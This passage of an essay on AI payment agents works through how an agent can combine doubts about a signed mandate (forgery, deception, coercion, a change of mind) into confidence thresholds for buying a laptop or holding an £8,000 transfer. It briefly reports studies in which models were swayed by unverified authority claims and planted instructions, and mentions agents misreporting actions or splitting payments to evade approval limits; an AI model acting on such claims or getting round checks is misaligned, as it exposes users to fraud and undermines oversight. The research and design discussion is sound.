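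Derek Parfit described a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, she may well feel that she owes the promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

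Many people want this kind of help. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account was otherwise no more generous than an ordinary one, yet 28% accepted. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in a control group.

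The argument against obeying the earlier instruction is that the user has to live with the result and may now know something they didn't know then. They might object because of a craving or because of an unexpected rent bill. Obeying such instructions also allows abuse, because a coercer who dictates a mandate would want to include "ignore me if I tell you to stop", and the agent couldn't distinguish that from the same clause in the gambler's mandate.

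Under American agency law, the later self's decision mostly prevails. Under the Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's authority even after agreeing not to. The main exception is for a power that protects someone else's interest, which doesn't include the interest of the gambler's earlier self. Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023) states the exception in its usual form, under which revocation ends the agency unless the agent's power is "coupled with an interest" in the subject of the agency. A typical example is a lender who holds a borrower's shares as security, with power to sell them.

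Rivest's guaranteed period, in which the issuer promises not to withdraw the statement before a certain date, doesn't get round this. He thought that unconditional guarantees could work well if they were reasonably short, or if the issuer had the authority to make the statement hold for the whole period. A savings mandate that covers every payday isn't short, and the gambler's two selves dispute whether the issuer has that authority.

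An agent can keep to an earlier instruction not to spend more readily than to an earlier instruction to spend. GAMSTOP, the British scheme through which people bar themselves from licensed gambling sites, won't lift an exclusion before the chosen period ends, and the shortest period is six months. If the user was right to change their mind, they have missed some betting. But if an agent sends £8,000 after the user has said no, they may lose money they can't recover.

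A notice period is a reasonable compromise for the savings mandate. The user decides at the start that any cancellation will take effect after 48 hours. Most cravings pass in that time, and if the user still objects, the cancellation goes through. The wait can harm someone who suddenly needs the money, for instance to leave a violent partner, so the agent shouldn't enforce it on money the user may need for rent, food or travel.

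## Combining the gaps into a level of confidence

By day 9, the relying agent has some doubt about each of the six gaps in the laptop mandate. Before it can act, it has to combine those doubts into an overall probability that the user wants the laptop. The valid signature removes some of the doubts almost entirely but does not reduce the others.

### What the signature adds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is. For explanations $H_1$ and $H_2$ and evidence $E$, Bayes' rule gives

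$$\frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid E)}{\Pr(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_1)}{\Pr(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(H_1)}{\Pr(H_2)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 100 turns even odds into 100 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that a willing user signed. If $H_2$ is that a forger without the key produced the signature, the likelihood ratio is enormous, because a random guess at a signature on a common 256-bit curve passes about once in $10^{77}$ tries. The ratio is only about 1 if $H_2$ is that the user signed because of a lie or a threat, since that user's phone also produces a valid signature.

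Suppose an agent receives a request for the £8,000 transfer and considers only four explanations. The starting figures are illustrative.

| Explanation | Before checking the signature | After |
|---|---|---|
| Willing user | 71.2% | 89% |
| Forger without the key | 20% | Almost 0 |
| Deceived user | 8% | 10% |
| Coerced user | 0.8% | 1% |

The signature check rules out forgery, and the 20% probability assigned to forgery is divided among the other explanations in proportion to their earlier probabilities. A willing user therefore remains 8.9 times as likely as a deceived one, and the probability of deception rises slightly. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents, similarly treats payment mandates as strong evidence of the facts signed in them, but not of whether the basket matched the person's request.

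### A lower bound on confidence

The agent next estimates the chance that each gap is open, given the valid signature and everything else it knows. Call these chances $p_1$ to $p_6$. The chance that at least one gap is open can't exceed their sum, because adding them counts any case with two open gaps twice. It follows that

$$\Pr(\text{all six premises hold}) \ge 1 - (p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_6).$$

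This rule holds whether or not the gaps are independent, and they often aren't. For example, a controlling partner may know the user's PIN and also be able to frighten the user into signing. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby use the same rule for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They call the rule sound, though often highly conservative.

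All the figures below are illustrative. Only the 6.5% is calculated, and it depends on an assumed rate at which users change their minds.

| Gap | Laptop | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else used the device | 0.2% | 1% |
| The display was false | 0.5% | 1% |
| The user misunderstood the terms | 3% | 2% |
| Somebody deceived the user | 0.5% | 10% |
| Somebody coerced the user | 0.1% | 1% |
| The user has changed their mind | 6.5% | 0.1% |
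| **Total doubt** | **10.8%** | **15.1%** |
| **Confidence, at least** | **89.2%** | **84.9%** |

The bound isn't very conservative here. If the gaps were independent, multiplying the chances that each is closed would give 89.5% for the laptop and 85.5% for the transfer. If they overlapped as much as possible, with the smaller problems occurring only alongside the largest, the figures would be 93.5% and 90%. The chance that the user wants the action may be higher still, because a user whose partner approved the laptop on their phone might be glad to have it.

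The bound stops being useful when the doubts are larger. Six gaps at 20% each add up to 120%, which leaves the agent with no guarantee. High overall confidence also requires very little doubt about each gap. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of an argument with seven components and finds that 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% in each. With six gaps, a 95% bound allows an average doubt of 0.83% per gap. In the laptop example, the agent can't reach 95% confidence while the chance of a change of mind stays at 6.5%, however well it checks everything else.

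### Similar totals with different causes

The two bounds are about four percentage points apart, but the agent would need different evidence to raise each one, because a change of mind accounts for 60% of the doubt about the laptop, while deception accounts for 66% of the doubt about the transfer.

Suppose the agent asks, "Do you still want this?" and the user says yes. If the answer reduces the chance of a change of mind to 0.5%, the laptop's bound rises to 95.2%. For the transfer, the answer can at most remove the 0.1% chance of a change of mind, which raises the bound to 85.0%. A user who believes the money is going to a safe account will still say yes, as Mrs Philipp did. The agent should keep all six estimates because it can't tell from the total alone which question to ask.

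### Base rates

A base rate is how common something is among cases of the same type, before anyone looks at the details of this one. The 10% chance of deception would be far too high for an ordinary transfer to a new payee. It suits a transfer that already shows a strong warning sign, such as a caller's instruction to keep the payment secret. If the same transfer showed no such sign and the chance of deception were 0.1%, the bound would be 94.8%.

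Every payment belongs to several types, and the estimated chance of fraud depends on which one the agent uses. The £8,000 payment is a credit transfer, a large payment to a new payee, and perhaps also one requested just after an unexpected phone call. For the average European transfer, a sign 90 times as common in frauds as in genuine payments raised the chance of fraud only to about 1 in 560. If 1 in 100 payments requested after an unexpected call were fraudulent, the same sign would raise the chance to 48%. The agent should use the narrowest type for which its developers have enough cases to measure a fraud rate. For the laptop, that might mean separating card purchases from an established shop from those on a marketplace where anyone can sell.

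Base rates measured on payments that people made themselves may be too low for agents, because criminals who discover that an agent pays without asking questions have a reason to send it more victims.

### Why a second signature adds little

An agent might ask the phone to sign again as a further check on the transfer. If someone else has the phone and knows the PIN, they can produce the second signature as easily as the first. The second signature therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the chance that someone else used the device stays at 1%.

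A call to the user's workplace is better evidence. Suppose the agent would get a confirmation on 95% of such calls if the user had signed the payment, and on 5% if they hadn't. A confirmation is then 19 times as likely if the user signed as if they didn't, and it lowers the chance that someone else used the device from 1% to about 0.05%.

Most evidence lies somewhere between a repeat and an independent check. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ sources are worth

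$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Two sources with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.05.

A signature is closer to a yes-or-no report, and Shao and colleagues also calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. Journalists follow the same principle. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that the newsroom two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications.

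Several signers can also depend on one source. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the "authority cut" as the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a valid approval for a false claim. A two-of-three rule has a cut of two if each signer controls their own key and honest signers don't approve false claims. Bybit's three signers all relied on one web page, so they gave little more protection than one signer would have.

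Ignoring every repeated report is also a mistake. Shao and colleagues told four language models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they had discarded good evidence.

How much a second signature helps depends on which gap it is meant to close. A second signature from the same phone on day 9 gives almost no evidence about who is holding the phone. But if the user is holding it, the new signature is good evidence that they still want the laptop.

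### When another agent vouches for the mandate

A purchase may pass through several agents. The user's shopping agent might give the laptop mandate to a purchasing agent, which passes it to a payment agent. The shopping agent may have received the user's original request and the conversation around it. The payment agent may receive only an amount, a payee and some hashes, so it has less information about what the user wanted.

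Suppose the purchasing agent adds, "I have verified this mandate." Let $W$ mean that the user wants the purchase, $E$ the evidence the purchasing agent examined, and $M$ its message. If the message depends only on that evidence, then

$$\Pr(W \mid E, M) = \Pr(W \mid E).$$

The message gives no further evidence to a payment agent that has itself checked the same signature. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses the term "relay" for a messenger that faithfully passes on a record without adding its own observation.

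The purchasing agent may have evidence that the payment agent hasn't seen, such as a record of a call with the user. It should pass on the record so the payment agent can judge who made the call and what the user said. An assurance without the record can't justify more confidence than the evidence behind it, and the agent giving it may be mistaken or under an attacker's control.

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping the path of authority separate from the path of information. Authority should only narrow as one agent delegates to another. Every delegation in a chain can be valid even when the only evidence of the user's wishes is a single doubtful approval on day 0.

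### How language models weigh claims of authority

Language models don't reliably treat authority this way. Zhu and colleagues gave models claims such as "the expense is approved" in pairs of cases that looked identical, with the claim true in one and false in the other. When the claim was false, adding an authenticated delegation made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super choose to act 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The effect was similar when the claim was true, and the difference between true and false cases stayed within 4.2 points. No model could have told the paired cases apart, so the test doesn't measure judgement. But the delegation was equally common in true and false cases, so its likelihood ratio was 1, and it still changed at least a third of the decisions.

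Proof of identity can increase harm. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested models that assign work to four other agents, one of which has a harmful goal. Proving that the agents' identity labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three software environments. The largest increase was from 17.6 to 24.1 and the smallest from 16.7 to 16.9. They attribute this to the proof making the harmful agent's label more credible, though they tested proof of identity with only one model, MiniMax-M3.

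A claim of verification can be persuasive without proof. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, showed nine open-weight models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. All nine accepted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 points, even though anyone can type either phrase. Kawada and Kellis argue that a model can't establish where a message came from by reading text that an attacker could have written, so the check has to happen outside the text. A relying agent should give no weight to an order note that reads "user verified by phone" unless it can confirm the call separately.

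Models may also identify good evidence without using it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of 13 models, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable of two sources at least 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the sources' track records, GPT-6 Sol switched its choice to match, while Qwen3.8-27B's choices showed no overall change. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in medicine, where models gave too much weight to several reports of one clinical trial even when they could identify the shared origin.

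Instructing two other Qwen models to use an explicit rule for weighing evidence made them respond more strongly to track records, by 39 and 47 points. Developers should therefore test whether a warning sign changes what their agent does, as well as whether the agent can describe it.

### Whether their probabilities are reliable

A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. Calibration requires sound arithmetic and sound inputs, and current models are better at the arithmetic.

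*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' probabilities with exact answers. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models departed from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact answers in a task that supplied all the likelihoods, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a harder version once it could run code.

When the same researchers asked for the probabilities of related events in separate conversations, the answers usually contradicted one another. For instance, a model might assign probabilities that add up to more than 100% to two outcomes that can't both happen. Contradictions were much rarer within a single conversation. An agent should therefore estimate all six gaps in one conversation and let ordinary code do the arithmetic.

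The inputs are harder to trust. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a request for a confidence score could shift the score enough to change a decision based on a threshold. It recommends using such scores to trigger outside checks.

Older models also gave extreme estimates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that 99% of the likelihood ratios obtained from GPT-4o were infinite, meaning the model gave the evidence zero probability under one of the explanations. An agent that likewise assumed coercion could never produce a valid signature would rule out coercion whenever it saw one, and no later warning sign could change its conclusion.

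These experiments used puzzles, forecasts and invented scenarios, so their error rates don't carry over to mandates. A developer can measure calibration directly by recording the agent's estimates and later asking a sample of users whether they wanted the purchase. Some coerced users won't be able to answer truthfully, so the results will be least reliable for coercion.

### When ordered levels are better

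The laptop's 89.2% looks more precise than the guesses behind it. If the chance of a misunderstanding is anywhere from 1% to 10%, the bound is anywhere from 91.2% down to 82.2%. Numerical estimates are useful where someone has counted cases, as developers can with cancellations and banks can with fraud. Coercion and false displays leave far fewer records, so an estimate of 0.1% for either means little more than "unlikely".

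For those gaps, the agent can use three levels of doubt. Doubt is low if the agent has evidence that the gap is closed and has seen no warning sign. It is moderate if the agent has little or no evidence either way, or has seen a weak warning sign. It is high if the agent has seen a strong warning sign that remains unexplained.

| Gap | Laptop | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else used the device | Low | Moderate |
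| The display was false | Low | Moderate |
| The user misunderstood the terms | Moderate | Moderate |
| Somebody deceived the user | Low | High |
| Somebody coerced the user | Low | Moderate |
| The user has changed their mind | Moderate | Low |

A simple way to combine the levels of doubt is to take the highest, in keeping with Bloomfield and Rushby's description of confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon. The laptop then rates as moderate and the transfer as high, which separates them more clearly than 89.2% and 84.9% do. But this rule misses cases where several moderate doubts add up to more than a single high one. If the agent has even rough numbers, it can use the lower bound to catch these cases.

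Another approach is to count how many doubts the agent has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this as a "Baconian probability", written 4|6 for the laptop, where four of six doubts are resolved. The count is easy to check, but it treats every doubt as equally serious. If the agent resolved every doubt about the transfer except the one about deception, the transfer would score 5|6 and look safer than the laptop, even with a strong sign that the £8,000 was going to a criminal.

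## Proceeding, asking or declining

The agent is at least 89.2% confident that the user wants the laptop and at least 84.9% confident that they want the transfer. Although the figures are close, the agent should be willing to buy the laptop but should hold the transfer, because a mistaken transfer costs far more.

### The action threshold

Let $p$ be the agent's confidence that the user wants the action. Let $b$ be the benefit to the user if they want it and $L$ the loss if they don't, both compared with doing nothing. On average, proceeding is worth

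$$pb - (1-p)L,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+b}.$$

Suppose the laptop is returnable, so an unwanted one costs the user £30 in postage and wasted time, while a wanted one leaves them £40 better off. The threshold for buying it is then a 30/70 chance, or about 43%, that the user wants it. If the £8,000 goes to the wrong person, the user may lose all of it, while paying the builder today instead of next week is worth perhaps £50. The threshold for paying is then an 8,000/8,050 chance, or about 99.4%, that the money is going to the right person.

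Neither decision depends on the exact estimates. If the chance that the laptop's buyer misunderstood the terms were 10% instead of 3%, the agent's confidence would still be 82.2%, well above 43%. For the transfer, the agent's confidence would be 90% even on the most favourable assumption about how the risks overlap, which is still too low to proceed.

At a threshold of 99.4%, however, rough guesses can block legitimate payments. The threshold allows a total doubt of about 1 in 160, so an agent that assumed a 1% chance of someone else using the phone for every large payment would stop them all. Developers therefore need measured rates of fraud and device misuse for large payments, but not for laptop purchases.

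Using one figure for $L$ is also a simplification. The user loses £30 if they have changed their mind about the laptop, but could lose £580 if the shop is fake. A 0.5% chance of losing £580 is an average loss of £2.90, more than the £1.95 from a 6.5% chance of losing £30. An agent with separate estimates for the six gaps can multiply each estimate by the loss for that gap and add up the results.

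The agent should check the benefit as carefully as the loss. If a late payment would cost the user a £2,000 penalty, $b$ rises to £2,000 and the threshold for the transfer falls to 80%. At 84.9% confidence, the agent would then pay. Scammers invent deadlines for this reason, so the agent should count only a benefit that it can confirm from a source the payee doesn't control, such as the original building contract.

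### When a question is worth asking

Asking also has a drawback, because it interrupts the user. Let $c$ be the harm of the interruption, and suppose for now that the user always answers correctly. Asking is then worth $pb - c$, because the agent proceeds only if the user wants the action. Asking is better than doing nothing when $p > c/b$, and better than proceeding without asking when $p < 1 - c/L$. The agent should ask when its confidence lies between these two values.

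| Case | Decline below | Proceed without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, £1 interruption | 2.5% | 96.7% |
| Laptop, £4 interruption | 10% | 86.7% |
| Transfer, £4 interruption | 8% | 99.95% |

At 89.2% confidence, the agent should ask before buying the laptop if the interruption costs less than £3.24, which is the 10.8% doubt multiplied by the £30 loss. It should therefore ask if the interruption costs £1 and buy without asking if it costs £4. The agent should ask before making the transfer at almost any level of confidence.

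Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out this three-way choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could schedule a meeting, ask first, or leave the user alone.

Real answers are less reliable. "Do you still want this laptop?" mainly catches people who have changed their minds. If asking cuts the chance of an unwanted purchase from 6.5% to 0.5%, it prevents an average loss of about £1.80, so it is still worthwhile if the interruption costs the user £1, but not if it costs £2. If the user approves prompts as readily as Anthropic's testers, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, the question prevents an average loss of about 27p and isn't worth a £1 interruption.

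A question is useful only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does. Asking the same question about the transfer would therefore not help, however easy it was to ask. A yes would raise the agent's confidence only to 85.0%, so it would still have to hold the payment, and a no would confirm its decision to do so.

The agent has a better reason to ask about the laptop with the German keyboard. Suppose the laptop isn't returnable, and a user who didn't want it would lose £250 reselling it. The confidence threshold for buying then rises to 86%. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the keyboard would be a problem, its confidence falls to about 62%, so it shouldn't buy without asking. A correct answer would be worth about £25 on average, because the agent could then buy the laptop for users who don't mind the keyboard. That is more than the cost of interrupting the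 user, even if the cost is £4.

### What an interruption costs

Reading a prompt takes little time. Assuming the user's time is worth £20 an hour, the median decision in Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens cost about 9p with the short description and 18p with the consequence statement.

Asking mainly burdens people with extra effort and stress. The consequence statement took noticeably more effort than the short description, scoring 43.0 against 27.3 on a workload questionnaire, but it raised accuracy on questions about what was happening from 57.1% to 81.7%. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark et al., 2008) found that people who were interrupted worked faster to make up the time, but felt more stressed and frustrated.

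Timing can reduce this cost. In a 2008 study, Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey found that people were less frustrated by notifications that arrived at a natural break in their work. The same question about the laptop might cost £4 at three in the morning and £1 when the user is already talking to the agent. If the shop will hold the price until morning, the agent should wait until then to ask.

A question can also stop a purchase that the user wanted. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 8.3% of harmless requests when shown the short description and 14.2% when shown the consequence statement. If laptop buyers mistakenly refused at the higher rate, the lost purchases would cost about £5 on average, more than even a perfect answer could save. People judging their own shopping probably make fewer such mistakes than volunteers judging invented office tasks, and they can ask the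 agent to try again. But the result is still a reason not to add elaborate warnings to routine purchases.

### Prompt fatigue

Each prompt may also make later prompts less effective. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe users turning into "OK-button machines", for example when a coding agent asks for dozens of approvals while it reorganises one part of a program.

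Anthropic's experiment allows a rough estimate of this cost, since the refusal rate for dangerous commands fell by about 12 percentage points after 50 or more prompts. Suppose a user who has answered 50 prompts then has a 1 in 100 chance of receiving a fraudulent request for £8,000. The drop in vigilance then costs

$$0.01 \times 0.12 \times £8{,}000 = £9.60,$$

or about 19p for each of the 50 prompts. Shopping prompts may arrive days apart, and the experiment doesn't show whether attention recovers in between, so the true figure could be much lower.

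Developers still use approval prompts widely. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules. None checked each action against the user's original request in the way several academic papers propose. The count dates from April 2026, and Anthropic's coding agent now uses an automated check by default.

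An "always allow" button, a common remedy for prompt fatigue, removes the prompts but also widens the agent's permission. Wang and colleagues found no product with a systematic way to narrow it again. A user who approves one payment to a new shop hasn't agreed to every later payment there, so the relying agent shouldn't treat that approval as standing permission.

Asking for missing information seems to work better than asking for approval. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents that could ask for clarification did up to 74% better on vaguely specified tasks. An agent that asks about the German keyboard is asking for missing information.

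### Which check suits which gap

| Check | What it can expose | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the same device | A change of mind | Another person with the phone, a false display, a lie, a threat | The user's attention |
| Independent channel | Another person with the phone, a false display | A lie the user still believes, a threat from someone listening | Minutes, or longer if nobody answers |
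| Restating the consequences | A misunderstanding, sometimes a lie | Another person with the phone, a frightened user | More reading and more mistaken refusals |
| Delay | A change of mind, or a theft or scam that the user discovers in time | A patient abuser, a user who has forgotten the mandate | A late payment or a missed price |
| Payee verification | A wrong account number, a redirected invoice | A fraudster whose account is in the expected name | Very little |
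| Smaller or reversible first step | Usually nothing, but it limits the loss | Any problem still hidden when the agent takes the next step | Fees and extra time |

A second prompt on the same device goes through the same software to whoever is holding the device. If that person is the user and the software has not been tampered with, a user who no longer wants the laptop can decline. But a flatmate who approved the purchase with the user's PIN will approve it again, and malware that altered the first screen can alter the second.

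A deceived user who signed because of a false belief will also confirm because of it, even over an independent channel, as Mrs Philipp did by telephone. The agent has to test that belief when it talks to the user, or check the facts with someone else, such as the builder.

Payee verification is nearly free, so the agent should usually do it first. Euro-area banks have had to offer a name check similar to the British one since October 2025. The result is only as reliable as the source of the name. If a scammer told the user to enter "J. Harris" and the account belongs to a J. Harris, the check passes, so the agent should use the name on the original contract with the builder.

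Delaying a payment protects the user only if someone can act before it goes through. The agent can use the time to call the builder, and a user whose phone was stolen can report it. If nobody investigates or notifies the user, the agent will make the same payment a day later with the same doubts.

Splitting a payment may not lower the threshold enough for the agent to proceed. If the agent sends £800 of the £8,000 and gets a tenth of the benefit, the threshold is still 99.4% (800/805). If £800 is enough to keep the builder working and secures £40 of the £50 benefit, the threshold falls to 95.2%, which is still above the agent's confidence. A first payment is more useful if it produces evidence. The agent could send £1 and ask the builder whether it arrived, using a phone number known before the invoice was received. Confirmation from the number on the invoice would prove little, because a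 criminal who forged the invoice would also confirm receipt.

The loss depends on whether the payment can be reversed. $L$ is £30 because the user can return the laptop, so the agent should confirm the returns policy before it relies on the 43% threshold. Paying the builder by card might give the user some protection that a bank transfer doesn't.

A sensible sequence for the transfer is to hold the money, check the payee's name, call the builder on the old number, and then ask the user, through an independent channel, how they got the account details. If the builder says the account isn't theirs, the agent should decline. If the builder confirms it and the user's explanation fits, most of the doubt about deception disappears. If nobody answers, the agent still lacks the confidence to send the payment, though it hasn't learned that the payment is fraudulent.

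Hossain and colleagues built a similar distinction into the software behind their approval screen. It classifies an action as allowed, as a violation or as unknown, and "unknown" covers cases where the records are incomplete. The version they tested blocked both violations and unknowns. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations and, for one agent, cut the share of harmful actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Blocking unknowns makes sense for an £8,000 transfer, but an agent buying a £20 mouse can treat "unknown" as a small doubt and go ahead.

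### Developers' published rules

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and several cover approvals and costly actions. In *our approach to the model spec*, an earlier explanation of its Model Spec, OpenAI expects an agent to fill in details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which describes the revision of 29 October 2026, says the company wants its models to exercise judgement where instructions don't cover a situation while remaining faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists those values, among them minimising harm, which includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action.

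Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new text with the old. If a model expects the user might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check with the user. It can point out overlooked consequences, but it shouldn't act on a choice it only predicts the user will make. In the laptop example, the agent can mention a newer one but shouldn't cancel the purchase just because it predicts the user will regret it.

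The revision also moved the principle on controlling side effects from "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, to "user" level, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he noted a view that it makes little practical difference. A user could therefore write "don't check with me again" into a mandate. That instruction is only as trustworthy as the mandate that contains it, and a thief or a controlling partner would have reason to include it. The agent should follow it for the laptop but shouldn't treat it as evidence of who signed the transfer.

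Another rule that remains at root level is that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent that receives an odd-looking £8,000 mandate therefore can't assume the money is imaginary. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the Spec describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI admits its deployed models don't yet fully match it.

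In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic recognises that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It identifies the moment before a potentially destructive action as the time when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. This matches the threshold, since a destructive action has a large $L$.

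Under the constitution, Claude should also treat an approval relayed by an agent that lacks the authority to give it as a report that somebody approved. It should check consequential approvals against other information, especially if the action is harmful or irrevocable, and be sceptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. A payment agent that receives "the user has confirmed the £8,000" from a purchasing agent would therefore look for the record of that confirmation.

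Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The education technology magazine THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and would have a model fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training. The rule against workarounds matters most when an agent has asked for approval and got no answer. If payments over £5,000 need confirmation and nobody answers the phone, the agent shouldn't send two payments of £4,000 instead. OpenAI's revised Spec likewise bars a model from getting round a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

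OpenAI puts more weight on leaving the decision with the user, Anthropic on choosing the right moment to pause, and Microsoft on stopping when the rules require it. An agent can follow all three in the transfer case by pausing before it sends the money, telling the user why it paused, and not paying by another route if the check fails.

### The case for relying on the mandate

Many people would say that a valid mandate should normally be enough. The user set limits to avoid answering questions later, and an agent that keeps asking defeats that purpose. Wang and colleagues argue that a rule someone states directly is a more reliable guide to their intent than a model's inference. They had coding agents in mind, but a £600 limit is the same kind of rule.

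If only 1 in 560 transfers with a warning sign is fraudulent, as in the earlier example, an agent that stopped them all would hold up 559 genuine payments for every fraud it caught. It might also stop certain users more often, such as migrants who send money abroad or women secretly saving to leave their partners.

Liability rules are a further argument against agents adding their own tests to a valid mandate. British law already decides who bears the loss from many scams and unauthorised payments, and banks have more data on fraud than a shopping agent does. If each agent added its own test, a shop couldn't tell whether a valid mandate would lead to a sale. *Philipp* likewise separates carrying out a payment from judging whether it is wise.

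This argument works well for the laptop, but it distorts the calculation for the transfer. Suppose a refund scheme would cover all but £100 of the user's loss, whatever went wrong. If the agent counts only the user's loss, $L$ falls from £8,000 to £100 and the threshold falls to 67%. The agent would then send the money at 84.9% confidence, although the average loss to the user and the banks together would still be about £1,200. The refund only moves the loss to someone else, and the criminal still keeps the £8,000. The agent should therefore count the whole loss, even if the user won't bear most of it.

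### The case for asking more as the stakes rise

On the opposing view, the agent should inquire more carefully as the possible loss grows. The threshold supports this, because it rises from 43% to 99.4% with the stakes. *Etridge* is a legal precedent for routine checks without evidence of wrongdoing. Wang and colleagues add that some uncertainty would remain even with a better model, because only the user knows the missing fact.

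An agent that asks before acting is less open to the charge of paternalism than one that refuses. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible but not certain, others should warn him and then let him decide.

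The user who thinks the £8,000 is going to a safe account resembles the man who doesn't know about the bridge. The agent respects that user's wish to keep their money by holding the payment while it explains the danger. A user who knows that a builder has a poor reputation and wants to hire him anyway resembles the man who knows the risk. The agent can mention the builder's reputation once, and then it should pay.

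Mrs Philipp's case is difficult for this view, because a police officer had warned her and she still insisted. A warning doesn't always remove a false belief, especially if the fraudster has told the victim to expect it. An agent that obeyed every user who insisted after a warning would have sent £700,000 of her money to the fraudster.

The agent's refusal is less drastic than a bank's, however. A user whose agent declines to send £8,000 can still send it themselves through their banking app, so the refusal delays the payment but leaves the decision with them. The agent can therefore reasonably decline while a strong sign of fraud remains unexplained, even if the user insists. This reasoning fails for someone who can't easily use the banking app, such as a blind user who does all their banking through the agent. That user needs a quick way to reach someone at the bank who can discuss the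 payment and make it.

Both views can be right, but for different purchases. For cheap, reversible purchases, the agent should rely on the mandate unless it sees a specific warning sign. For large, irreversible payments, it should check routinely, and each check should target a gap that could realistically exist. The hardest cases lie in between, such as a partly refundable £900 holiday deposit, where a modest change in $b$ or $c$ can change what the agent should do. Developers could let users choose how often the agent asks about these cases, provided that a choice to be asked less often takes effect only after a day.

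### What to record and what to tell the user

If the user disputes a payment months later, the agent's own record can show why it acted. For each decision about more than a trivial sum, it should keep:

- the mandate and the result of the signature check
- its estimate or level of doubt for each gap, with the evidence behind it
- the figures it used for $L$, $b$ and $c$
- any question it asked, with the exact words, the channel, the time and the answer
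- any check it couldn't complete
- the decision and the reason for it

Software outside the agent's control should log events, such as calls made and answers received, because an agent misled by planted instructions may also misreport what it did. The log should distinguish "the builder confirmed the account" from "the user said the builder had confirmed the account", and "not checked" from "no problem found".

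Suspicions of coercion should not appear in any log that the user's devices display. If the provider stores them at all, it should limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

What the agent tells the user should depend on what it did. After buying the laptop, it should give the facts the user needs to undo a mistake: "I bought the laptop for £580. It arrives on Thursday, and you can return it within 14 days." Reading this takes less attention than answering a prompt, and a user who has changed their mind can still return the laptop.

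When the agent asks, it should make both answers equally easy to give. A large green "Continue" button beside a small grey "Cancel" link will produce more approvals, but they will be weaker evidence of consent.

When the agent declines a payment, it should say clearly that no money has moved, because a user who thinks the builder has been paid may ignore his reminders. It should then say what would resolve the problem: "I haven't sent the £8,000. The account name doesn't match your builder's. Please call him on the number you used before this invoice."

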